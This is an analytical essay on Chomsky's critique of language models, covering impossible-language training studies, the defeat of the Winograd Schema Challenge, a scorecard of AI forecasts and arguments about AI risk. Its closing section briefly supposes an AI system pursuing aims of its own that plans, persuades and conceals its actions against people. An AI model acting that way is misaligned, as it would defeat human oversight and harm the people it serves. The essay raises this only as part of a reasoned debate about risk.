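Critics objected first to the shuffles. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro (who also worked on the imaging study) and colleagues (2025) argue that randomly shuffled words have no structure and so are not a language, possible or impossible. Bowers and Mitchell make the same point and add that the shuffles based on sentence length amount to a separate random language for each length. They find it unsurprising that many languages are harder to learn than one.

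They are right about the random shuffle. A sentence of nine pieces can be shuffled into 9! = 362,880 orders. If all are equally likely, even a perfect predictor faces up to log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 extra bits of uncertainty per sentence, or about 2 bits per piece. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so the shuffle alone can multiply it by about four. GPT-2's high perplexity on this text is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-2 can learn.

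The same objection does not apply to every alteration. Anyone who knows the rule for a fixed rearrangement can undo it, so the altered text contains as much uncertainty as the original. A perfect predictor would reach the same perplexity on both, so any gap must come from the learner. Shuffling each group of three pieces in the same way is a fixed rearrangement, and one rule covers sentences of any length. GPT-2 still learned this version less well than English.

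Bowers and Mitchell argue more generally from the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They infer that GPT-2 was bound to fail on something, so its failures are uninformative, whereas its successes on impossible languages refute it as a model of human learning. This is a fair point about how to weigh the results, but the theorems, if they apply, also contradict the 2023 essay's description of such programs as "unlimited" in what they can learn.

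Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-authored the 2024 experiment, reply that Bowers and Mitchell misreport it by saying that only two impossible languages were harder than English, when all of them were. Bowers and Mitchell had also written that GPT-2 learned the rest "almost as easily as English", which is accurate for reversal and counting. Both sides agree that the impossible languages were harder to learn, but they disagree about how much the size of the gap matters.

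### Counting words and finding phrases

The counting experiment has a different weakness. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) observes that the marker is next to the verb in the near-English version but four words away in the counting version. The comparison therefore changes both the type of rule and the distance. But the linguists' claim about phrases concerns rules that connect words at a distance, as in English questions, not rules that put words side by side.

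Hunter proposes keeping the distance and changing only the type of rule. One version puts the marker four words after the verb, and the other puts it after the verb's object:

| Counting rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

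If GPT-2 learned the phrase rule more easily, its learning would match the human preference that linguists care about. Producing millions of sentences for this test is difficult, because a program would have to find the end of every object, and linguists disagree about what counts as an object in some sentences. Kallini and Potts welcome the proposal and consider it an open question which models would learn the phrase rule more easily. Without that test, the marker experiment shows that GPT-2 learns rules more easily when they span short distances, but not that it learns phrase rules more easily than counting rules.

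People can learn a simple counting rule in an experiment, as the German speakers did, so Hunter does not expect a human-like learner to fail completely at counting. The relevant measure is how much more easily the learner acquires the phrase rule than the counting rule.

### Beyond English

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the shuffles and reversals in 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences so that every model learned from the same content. The English text had about 10 million words. In 11 of the languages, the natural text had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every measured stage of training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring pieces gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.353). Some of the gaps in French and Portuguese shrank during training until they were no longer significant.

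They then compared every natural language with every altered one and found that some natural languages were harder. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier that used perplexity to separate natural from altered languages scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect separation. This comparison is rougher than the one within each language, because perplexity is an average per word piece and the software divides Arabic and English words differently.

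Another of their experiments shows that perplexity can be misleading. They rearranged only the words within noun phrases, producing sentences such as "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." Linguists know of no language with this order, though that doesn't prove it impossible. The rearranged texts had lower perplexities than natural ones in all four languages tested, although only the English differences were significant. Even a version with the usual English order had lower perplexity than real English, probably because real English has exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days". Removing them made the text more regular and therefore easier for any learner to predict.

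The result changed when the researchers instead had each model choose between two orders of the same sentence. Models trained on either of the two orders that no known language uses chose the order they were trained on less consistently than models trained on natural text did. This held in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a much less favourable result. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages, about 90 million words each, and applied six alterations. The natural version was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance (p = 0.892). In most comparisons, the two learning curves were almost identical.

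| Alteration | Languages in which the natural version was easier |
|---|---|
| Swapping neighbouring words | 8 of 9 |
| Reversing the whole sentence | 2 of 9 |
| Swapping the first and third words | 2 of 9 |

Swapping the first and third words turns "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" into "Ideas green colorless sleep furiously". The other words stay in place, so the swap is unlikely to have changed the average perplexity much.

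Full reversal is a more serious failure, but it is also the least clearly impossible of the six. Reversing "the man hit the ball" gives "ball the hit man the", which keeps every phrase of the original together, so a learner sensitive only to phrases would have no basis for preferring English to its reverse. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that reversal does not conflict directly with phrase structure, but they count it as impossible because it disturbs other things that languages share, such as the relation between a pronoun and the noun it stands for.

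Their total of 54 also doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of alterations. One alteration favoured natural language in almost every case, while two mostly favoured the altered version. They report 81 hours of computing time at about an hour per experiment, which is enough for only one run of each of their 81 texts (nine languages, each with six altered versions and three comparison texts). So when two curves almost coincide, chance may have decided which was lower.

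Ziv and colleagues list several differences from the 2024 experiment that might explain the disagreement. They split text into words more simply, trained on a different amount of text and did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They argue that a real preference for human languages should survive such changes. This seems right if the preference is meant to explain why no human community speaks an impossible language. The disagreement shows only that the preference is weak enough for details of the training to matter, not that the earlier measurements were wrong.

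### The probability of one bad sentence

Instead of training new models on altered languages, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested eight existing ones on English sentences. They used 50 sentences of each kind and measured how much surprisal increased when they changed the ending of an ordinary sentence:

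| Kind of sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | John was craving a glass of cold water. |
| Rarer wording | John was craving a glass of cold beer. |
| Ungrammatical | John was craving a glass of water cold. |
| Odd in practice | John was craving a glass of cold tears. |
| Odd in meaning | John was craving a glass of cold laptops. |

The ungrammatical sentences had surprisal comparable to that of the sentences about tears, and the sentences about laptops consistently had higher surprisal than both. If probability were a good guide to grammar, the ungrammatical sentences should have had the highest surprisal.

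Like GPT-2's preference for "Snails died the old", this is a good reason not to infer from surprisal alone that a sentence is ungrammatical. But "water cold" is a mistake in English rather than a sample of an impossible language, since many languages put the adjective after the noun. Leivada and colleagues did not measure whether a language that consistently used an impossible rule would be harder for a model to learn. Their sentences also don't show that the models lack knowledge of word order, since a model can be sensitive to grammar and still assign higher surprisal to a phrase about cold laptops.

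### The experiments of 2026

In February 2026, Ziyan Wang and Longlong Ma released *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, a partial replication of the GPT-2 experiment, and revised it in May. They reversed whole sentences and also invented a counting rule that put the word "NOT" at the end of a sentence with an odd number of words and at the beginning of one with an even number, as in "NOT The horse has enjoyed the school".

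They used both a set of 10,000 simple computer-generated sentences and the BabyLM text. The figures below are the loss at the end of training, a measure of prediction error that is the natural logarithm of perplexity:

| Training text | Natural | Counting rule | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| BabyLM | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

On the small set, both altered versions had about twice the loss of natural English. On BabyLM, the reversed text still had a loss 1.26 times as high (a perplexity of about 34 instead of 17). The counting rule made almost no difference there, and its final loss was slightly lower than that of natural English. Recurrent networks showed little difference between the versions on either dataset, which fits the 2020 study behind the essay's claim.

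Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, and they warn that this rules out formal statistical conclusions. Still, their results make it harder to generalise about reversal. Reversed text was slightly harder to learn than English in the 2024 experiment, easier in most of the languages Ziv and colleagues tested, and much harder in Wang and Ma's. The near-tie on the counting rule is more consistent with earlier work. A larger and more varied text may give the network enough training to overcome the difficulty.

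An experiment from August 2026 supports the idea that some impossible patterns are slow to learn but not out of reach. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built artificial languages in which nearby symbols give no help at all. They call a language k-antilocal if

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for every n ≤ k

Here W is the next symbol, Cₙ is the n symbols just before it, and I is the information that one gives about the other. Interleaving two predictable sequences, A₁A₂A₃… and B₁B₂B₃…, as A₁B₁A₂B₂A₃B₃… produces such a language with k = 1. Each symbol then gives no information about the next one but helps to predict the one after that. With more sequences, the useful symbols are further back. The comparison languages contained the same sequences placed end to end, so they had the same total uncertainty.

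McInnerney and colleagues trained GPT-2 on eight such pairs, with k from 1 to 8, three times each. Every model finished within 1 per cent of the best possible score, but the interleaved languages took noticeably longer to learn, especially during the first 5,000 training steps, and the delay generally grew with k. A model trained to fill in blanks, which could use the words on both sides, had no such delay. This suggests that the preference for nearby clues comes from predicting text in one direction, as Kallini and colleagues had supposed.

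The languages had only six symbols and very simple patterns, so the results might differ for real languages. Even so, the result suggests that the timing of a measurement matters, because a gap early in training may mean only that the network learns one language more slowly and would eventually learn both equally well.

### Three readings of "equal facility"

Much of the quarrel comes from reading the essay's sentence in different ways.

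Taken literally, the claim of "equal facility" means that models learn both kinds of language equally well. The results for GPT-2 contradict this. The best evidence comes from fixed shuffles within small groups, which add no uncertainty to the text. Natural language was easier to learn than these shuffles in almost every language that Yang, Aoyama and colleagues tested. In the most critical study, it was also easier than text with swapped neighbours in eight of the nine languages. A model that treated all patterns alike would not show these differences. For counting rules, though, the claim is close to true.

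The experiments support a weaker reading, that the models have no sharp boundary between possible and impossible languages. Difficulty rises gradually from English through small shuffles to large ones, and some natural languages have higher perplexities than some altered ones. This would separate models from people only if the human boundary were sharp, which nobody has shown. Kallini and Potts think that human language learning is also a matter of degree. They concede that the work of Ziv's group gives a "more mixed picture", and propose using both the matches and the mismatches to find out which features of a network make it more like a human learner. One idea is to limit the network's memory, since a transformer effectively has perfect recall of a long stretch of text.

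The interpretation closest to Chomsky's concern is that the models don't share the human boundary between possible and impossible languages, wherever their own may lie. No experiment so far has ruled this out, and several results point towards it. GPT-2 counts word pieces more easily than words, learns counting rules with little trouble and seems more sensitive to distance than to phrases. But none of these studies reports a result for the most direct test, Hunter's comparison of a phrase rule with a counting rule at a distance. All the training experiments also used small models, mostly the smallest GPT-2, so they leave open whether today's much larger models would have stronger or weaker preferences.

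### A learner without human limits

Even if language models did not share the human boundary between possible and impossible languages at all, this would count against them only as theories of how people learn. Futrell and Mahowald argue that the models could still be useful for that purpose, since a model can share some human biases and not others. Their argument is reasonable for a bias such as locality, which a researcher can isolate and study, but it gives less support to using a whole language model as a stand-in for a child.

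Kallini and colleagues thought that the claim, if true, might also cast doubt on LLMs as a basis for robust language abilities, but that does not follow. A camera that records ultraviolet light, which people cannot see, is a poorer model of the human eye but not a poorer camera. Similarly, a network that can learn both English and a version of English with its verb endings four words late has learned everything English requires and something more.

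A learner that can pick up a wider range of patterns may also need more data. Biases that rule out most patterns in advance let a child learn from little speech, and Bowers and Mitchell connect the models' success with impossible languages to the enormous amount of text the models need. If they are right, a developer with enough text can make up for a model's lack of human limits.

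## What the critique implied for AI capability

If enough text can make up for a model's lack of human limits, linguists may learn little about children from a language model that still becomes very capable. People who quoted Chomsky on AI often conflated two claims. The first, that language models explain nothing about language, implies no forecast about their capabilities, because a method can work long before anyone can explain it. Bakers raised bread for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive. The second, that the method behind language models cannot produce intelligence, is a forecast that events can refute.

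Chomsky made the claim about explanation steadily from 2011 onwards. He made the forecast less often, and its wording changed from year to year.

### From better predictions to "cannot"

On the 2011 panel, Chomsky conceded that statistics would predict swarming bees better than bee scientists do. He repeated the concession to Katz in 2012, using the weather as an example. Someone could assume that tomorrow in Cleveland will resemble yesterday, add a guess about the sun's effect, and keep correcting the guesses against what happened. Chomsky expected this to give "a pretty good approximation" of tomorrow's weather without showing how weather works. He thought the statistical approach to language might likewise lead to "some effective engineering". These remarks set no limit on what the engineering could achieve.

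Chomsky's remark in October 2013 sounds more like a forecast. In *Noam Chomsky on AI*, Danaylov (2013) quotes him as asking, "Can we design a theory of being smart?" and answering, "We're eons away from doing that." The interview's headline calls the singularity, a future in which machines surpass human intelligence, science fiction.

But Chomsky had just defined a program as a theory written in a notation that a machine can execute, and complained that existing programs give no insight. His remark could therefore mean that nobody will soon write a smart program, or that nobody will soon understand what intelligence consists of. He also dismissed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-show program Watson as little more than publicity. Both had beaten human champions, so he can hardly have meant they performed badly.

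Taylor reports in *‘Playing with fancy toys’* that Chomsky, speaking at the Web Summit in Lisbon in 2022, called AI systems "good engineering" but "not good science". He valued live transcription, which helps people who, like him, are hard of hearing, but he saw no point to GPT "beyond helping some student fake an exam". In these remarks he gave a low estimate of the technology's uses but made no claim about what it could never do.

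Chomsky and colleagues made that stronger claim in March 2023. They described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the moment when machines surpass people in insight, creativity and every other distinctively human faculty, and wrote that its "dawn is not yet breaking". They argued that the "revelation of understanding" cannot occur if "machine learning programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field".

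"Revelation" can be read generously as people's understanding of themselves, the subject that opens the essay. On that reading, the sentence is about explanation again. But the essay also makes claims about performance. It says that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious", though it allows that such programs might be useful in some narrow domains, such as helping with programming and suggesting rhymes for light verse.

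The essay's longest piece of evidence for a fixed limit is a conversation about Mars. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make the planet habitable for people. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and, when pressed, said that as an AI it had no personal perspective. The essay concludes that such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". But it also says that ChatGPT's programmers restricted it to avoid a repeat of Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which had posted racist and misogynistic messages. If developers trained ChatGPT to avoid taking sides, its evasive answers show little about what it could have done with different training.

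Two months later, Chomsky told Polychroniou that programs would "definitely" surpass human performance. He expected greater computing power and better programming to bring more useful applications, including in science, and cited recent progress on protein folding. He applied "cannot in principle" only to competence. Since Watumull wrote the essay and Chomsky only advised on it, the broader forecast may be more Watumull's than his. But Chomsky said he agreed with the essay, and most readers in March could not have known that he would separate competence from performance in May.

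### Why language looked like the last problem

In the 2010s, many experts believed that a machine would master language only when it had general intelligence. Critics of statistical AI and people who worried about its dangers shared this assumption.

Barbara Partee, who helped to found the formal study of meaning in linguistics, explained part of the reasoning on the 2011 panel. Linguists understood fairly well how word meanings combine into sentence meanings, she said, but the word meanings themselves were "really hard", according to MIT's transcript. She cited Hilary Putnam's example that he could not tell a beech from an elm. The two words still differ in meaning in his English, so their meanings can't consist only of what he knows. Word meanings also draw on common sense, visual imagery and culture. A machine would therefore seem to need much of people's other knowledge to use words as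 they do.

Partee was fairly sure that the best search engines of the time did not analyse the meaning of a question at all. She thought machines that "really know and use semantics as we study it" were probably still far off, and she supposed that any intelligent use of language requires knowing semantics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on the same assumption in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. He reported a common view that understanding language as well as an adult does is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. Anyone who solved the problem would either have such a machine already or be close to building one.

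The term "AI-complete" imitates complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are. In that field, a problem is "complete" for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Mathematicians prove this by showing how to translate the other problems into it. Nobody had shown how to turn a program that understands English into one that proves theorems, so calling both tasks "AI-complete" expressed a hunch that they were very hard. In the online discussion of KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence Reading Group*, one reader looking for the weakest argument in Bostrom's first chapter chose its acceptance of AI-completeness. Bostrom himself noted that a problem that looks hopelessly complicated sometimes has a surprisingly simple solution.

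### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque turned the assumption into a test, named after an example by Terry Winograd, an AI researcher, from 1972. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain it with this pair:

```
The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.
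```

With "big", the thing that causes the trouble is the trophy. With "small", it is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so to tell what "it" refers to, a reader has to know that a thing fails to fit when it is too large or its container is too small. A Winograd schema is a minimal pair like those in earlier sections, but it tests meaning instead of grammar.

The program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must identify what the pronoun refers to. A simple trick, such as always picking the nearest noun, gives the right answer for one sentence and the wrong answer for the other, so its expected score is 50 per cent. The designers also excluded pairs that could be solved by word association. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills cannot be pregnant. In another pair, they replaced a racing car that zoomed past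 a school bus with a delivery truck, because "racing car" and "fast" so often occur together.

Levesque and colleagues predicted that access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much". They were most confident about Winograd's own example, in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". They called it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the referent of "they" from the councillors to the demonstrators. To work out the referent, a reader must apply background knowledge that the sentence does not contain, which is what Levesque and colleagues meant by thinking.

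Levesque first proposed the test in 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, record what happened next:

| Date | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Public contest at an AI conference | Little better than chance |
| 2018 | Schemas rewritten as true-or-false questions | No better than always giving the commoner answer |
| May 2019 | The standard 273 sentences | 72.5% |
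| June 2019 | True-or-false version | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The standard 273 sentences | 90.1% |

People scored 92.1 per cent in a study of 143 schemas from the standard collection. The successful programs were transformers trained first to predict words in a large amount of text and then on similar problems, with no built-in theory of containers or town politics.

The designers were right that the sentence lacks the knowledge a reader needs, but other sentences contain it. People write about things that are too big for their boxes, and about officials who ban marches for fear of trouble. A count of the words that occur near "feared" would miss most of this knowledge, but a network that learns to predict whole passages can pick up some of it. Levesque and colleagues wrote before such networks existed and had not allowed for that.

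Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, concluded instead that the programs passed without acquiring common sense. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in an email of February 2011 that clever engineers would solve the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy, a specialist in language technology, had said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his program scored the 72.5 per cent.

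In 2019, researchers tried to rescue the Winograd schema test by collecting about 44,000 new problems and using an algorithm to remove those that simple classifiers could solve. A program soon scored 91.2 per cent on the remaining problems, against 94 per cent for people. Many of the problems were poor, including one about tables and tablecloths that gave the answer away. In 2022, programs that chose the right noun still seemed unable to pick the right explanation for the choice. This was good evidence at the time that their understanding was shallow.

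If Kocijan and colleagues are right, though, the assumption behind the test was wrong. A machine without general intelligence can perform nearly as well as a person on a language task that seemed to require it. Machines were far from common sense in 2011, but it did not follow that fluent language was equally far off, and ChatGPT appeared eleven years later.

### Forecasts from the other side

Two years before the MIT panel, Norvig and his Google colleagues Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira had argued the opposite. Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, summed up their article as advice to stop trying to write "extremely elegant theories" and to "embrace complexity". Anderson (2015), in *Creating a Data-Driven Organization*, quotes their claim that "simple models and a lot of data" beat more elaborate models with less data.

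"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", a 2009 paper Norvig co-wrote, argued that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. The paper was right about data, but the models that succeeded were not simple. N-gram models never became chatbots, however much text they were trained on. The elaborate models that lost relied on detailed rules written by experts.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had always worked best in the long run. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition,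 statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton called the lesson bitter because building in knowledge satisfies the researcher and helps at first, but later holds the system back.

Language fits Sutton's pattern well, because linguists know a great deal about syntax and the developers of chatbots hardly used that knowledge. But his argument applies to engineers whose computers get faster every year. A child's brain does not, so the argument is compatible with the view that children need innate help because they have so little data. Sutton does not consider language models a clean example of his lesson. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

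In October 2023, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, another Google researcher, made the boldest claim on this side in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that models such as ChatGPT had achieved breadth, the most important part of general intelligence. Earlier AI programs did one job each, while the new models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and take on an unfamiliar task from instructions. They granted that the models had many flaws, and compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every later one is better.

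### What later models did in mathematics

The essay's claim that machine learning systems' predictions will always be "superficial and dubious" is easiest to test in mathematics, where people can check an answer step by step. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, within the contestants' time limit. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

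The essay called it "pseudoscience" when programs predict how bodies move without using Newton's laws. An olympiad proof differs from such a prediction because it has to show why the answer is right. The problems were new, so neither model could have memorized the solutions. But every olympiad problem has a solution, and somebody has already chosen what to prove.

Other results go beyond problems with known answers. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions are changed further. Among other discoveries, the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications of single numbers, which can be complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

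Early AI programs often searched through every possible proof, and Bostrom's book explains why this fails for long ones. With five axioms and one rule of inference, finding a five-line proof takes at most 5⁵ = 3,125 attempts. Finding a 50-line proof takes up to 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for any computer to try. A system that finds long proofs therefore needs some way to tell which steps are worth trying.

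Mathematics also directly tests the ability to say "what could and could not be the case", which the essay called the most critical for any intelligence. A counterexample shows that a general claim is false, and a proof shows that a claim could not be false. The olympiad models had to write proofs, and experienced markers accepted them for five of the six problems.

The essay's critique is stronger for problems that have no automatic test of whether an answer is good. AlphaEvolve needs people to choose the problem and supply a program that scores every attempt.

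Chomsky and colleagues wrote that intelligence needs "creative criticism" as well as creative conjectures. In AlphaEvolve, much of the criticism comes from outside the language model. Still, AlphaEvolve found a new algorithm, which is far more than Chomsky and colleagues led readers to expect from programs they thought useful for light verse.

### Scoring the forecasts

The forecast scores in the table are based on what AI systems could do by December 2026, regardless of how they worked internally. A forecast that can be read two ways has a score for each reading.

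| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009 | Simple models with a lot of data will beat elaborate ones with less | Right about data, wrong about simple models |
| Partee, 2011 | Machines that know and use semantics as linguists study it are probably far off | Open as worded. Wrong if it meant machines that use language well |
| Chomsky, 2011–12 | More data will bring better predictions | Right |
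| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | A large body of text will not help much with Winograd schemas | Wrong by 2019 |
| Chomsky, 2013 | A "theory of being smart" is "eons away" | Wrong about smart programs. Nobody yet has a full theory of intelligence |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Adult-level language will arrive with general intelligence or just before it | Partly right. Fluent chatbots came first, and broad ability followed within a few years but is still uneven |
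| Sutton, 2019 | Learning and search with more computing power will beat built-in knowledge | Right so far |
| Chomsky and colleagues, March 2023 | Predictions by machine learning "will always be superficial and dubious" | Wrong |
| Chomsky and colleagues, March 2023 | The "revelation of understanding" cannot come from programs like ChatGPT | Wrong if it meant solving hard intellectual problems. Open if it meant understanding the human mind |
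| Chomsky, May 2023 | Programs will surpass human performance | Right in a growing number of fields |
| Norvig and Agüera y Arcas, October 2023 | AGI is already here | Right about breadth. Wrong at the time if AGI has to do most jobs as well as people |

Several of these scores depend on how terms are defined. Bostrom's forecast looks better if ChatGPT did not yet understand language as well as an adult, because the gap between language and general ability is then shorter. The Winograd forecast and the "superficial and dubious" claim failed regardless of definitions. Chomsky's own record is better than his reputation suggests, since he expected improvement in all of his clearest statements about performance, in 2011, 2012 and May 2023.

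Those statements gave no dates, however, so they are easy to satisfy. Someone who predicts that programs will one day surpass people can be right even if they expect it to take 200 years. Sutton gave no date either, but he identified what would drive the progress, so a reader who wanted to know how able AI would be by 2026 would have learned more from him.

Many people besides linguists expected too little of AI. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting* on a contest to predict AI's scores on several tests. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, to be 12.7 per cent by June 2022. The best score that month was 50.3 per cent, a level they had not expected before 2025. On a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent, and the best model scored 67.5 per cent.

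The essay's error was different in kind from the forecasters', although the contest makes the critics' error look ordinary. A forecaster who expects 13 per cent and sees 50 has misjudged the speed of progress and can adjust the estimate. Someone who writes "cannot" is claiming that no amount of this type of progress will be enough and, if that proves wrong, has to explain why the argument failed.

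### Whether today's systems are "programs like ChatGPT"

A defender of the essay can reply that developers changed the programs, so the argument did not fail. The ChatGPT of March 2023 answered immediately from what it had learned in training. Its successors add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, long reasoning, and tools such as search engines and programs they write and run.

Newer training methods, written-out reasoning and external tools supply much of what "The False Promise of ChatGPT" found missing. The essay described ChatGPT as producing "statistically probable outputs", but training on mathematics problems rewards a correct answer even if it was improbable. It described human thought as based on "possible explanations and error correction", and a model that writes out its reasoning can try an idea, find a contradiction and go back. Some of the tools, such as calculators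 and proof checkers, follow explicit rules and contain no statistics.

When Beguš and colleagues asked models to diagram sentences, o1 did far better than GPT-4, which gives the defence some support. If o1's long reasoning made the difference, the critique may have been right that the chatbots of early 2023 lacked something important.

But the essay's wording leaves little room for this escape. It refers to "machine learning programs like ChatGPT", and reinforcement learning is machine learning. ChatGPT itself had already been trained with it, and a chatbot of 2026 is still a neural network that learns in the same two stages, from text and then from rewards. The essay also groups Google's and Microsoft's chatbots with ChatGPT, and it is hard to see why it would exclude ChatGPT's direct successors.

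They traced the defects to the absence of an innate grammar and of explanatory principles, but developers remedied them by rewarding networks for getting things right, without building in either. The networks learned whatever principles they now use. Gary Marcus, who appeared with Chomsky at the Web Summit, complained there that chatbots were "sucking the oxygen away from cognitive science". He thought they drew resources from research that would lead to a better kind of AI. Yet the most capable systems of 2026 descend from the chatbots, and none came from a rival programme based on a theory of the human mind.

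Defenders of the critique can still make a narrower claim, that a network trained only to continue text and made to answer at once would not have solved the olympiad problems. This is plausible, since developers probably would not have added further training and reasoning before the answer if these had made no difference.

AlphaEvolve's need for an automatic test suggests that a more lasting limit may lie in work that computers cannot check. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for a calculation or a formal proof. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a research question is worth asking or which of ten findings matters most. If models turn out to be poor at such judgments while they keep improving at everything checkable, critics will have found a real weakness in the method, but it will stem from a lack of rewards for training and have little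 to do with universal grammar. If models also make these judgments well, even the narrower claim will not help predict what AI can do.

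## What the critique implied for AI risk

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on how able the systems become, so anyone who thinks language models are a dead end has a reason to worry less. Written out in full, the reasoning from linguistics to reassurance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems that learn from statistics lack grammar and understanding.
2. Without grammar and understanding, a system cannot become generally able.
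3. Only a generally able system is dangerous.
4. Therefore the danger from systems that learn from statistics is remote.

The conclusion follows only if "understanding" means the same thing in the first two premises. The linguistic evidence for premise 1 is about the kind of knowledge human speakers have. In premise 2, the word has to cover whatever a system needs to get things done. A system could lack the human kind of knowledge and still get a great deal done.

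The argument also depends on all three premises being true. Suppose someone in March 2023 was 90 per cent sure of each premise, and the three were independent. The chance that all three were true would then be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. That leaves a 27 per cent chance that at least one was false, in which case the argument gave no reassurance. This is substantial doubt, though it is not the probability of a catastrophe.

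### Who has argued this way

Chomsky and colleagues argued for the first two premises in their 2023 essay but did not draw the conclusion. They began with two worries, that machine learning would "degrade our science and debase our ethics", neither of which concerns systems that people cannot control. They also called ChatGPT "so little a thing" beside the human mind, which a reader could easily take as reassurance.

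The 2013 headline in which Chomsky calls the singularity science fiction seems closer to the full argument, but the remark Danaylov quotes under it is not about danger.

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books in 2014. He argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them and are not conscious, so they cannot have real motives, and he concluded that superintelligent computers rising up against people were not a real danger. His argument depends more on computers lacking motives than on limits to what they can do, so it does not cover a machine that causes harm without having motives.

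Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made nearly the whole argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022). They argue that no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the human mind, and include a chapter on why machines will not master human language. Their reasons come mainly from the mathematics of complex systems, not from universal grammar.

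### Missiles, ants and coffee

Chomsky himself rejected the conclusion. In May 2023, Polychroniou asked him whether AI's lack of a moral faculty made it less of a threat, and suggested that the opposite might be true. Chomsky agreed that AI has no moral faculty and said that AI engineering "can pose severe threats" unless people control it carefully.

He gave two examples. If hospitals automated patient care, the system would make errors that human judgment would have caught. And if people stopped evaluating the threats that automated missile-defence systems report, it "would be the end of human civilization". He said the historical record shows this, though he did not name a case. The best-known case is from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm; the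 system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

A missile-defence system could start a war without having general ability, so premise 3 is false as it stands. The danger comes from giving a system authority it lacks the judgment to use. The system's lack of understanding increases that danger, as the octopus's does for the castaway who unknowingly asks it for help with a bear.

Chomsky also mentioned disinformation, defamation and the imitation of people's voices. He sympathised with efforts to control such threats but suspected that "the genie is out of the bottle", because malicious people and institutions can probably evade safeguards. He added that this was no reason not to try.

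None of his examples involves an AI system that pursues aims of its own. A defender of the reassuring argument could therefore limit premise 3 to that danger. The narrower premise is more plausible, since a system that worked against people would need to plan, write programs, persuade and conceal its actions. But the argument then depends heavily on premise 2, which Chomsky's remarks undermine. He told Polychroniou that the desert ants in his backyard have minuscule brains but navigate far better than people, and that there is "no Great Chain of Being with humans at the top". If an ant can outperform people without a humanlike mind, a program might too. Systems with no built-in grammar have since outperformed people in a growing number of fields.

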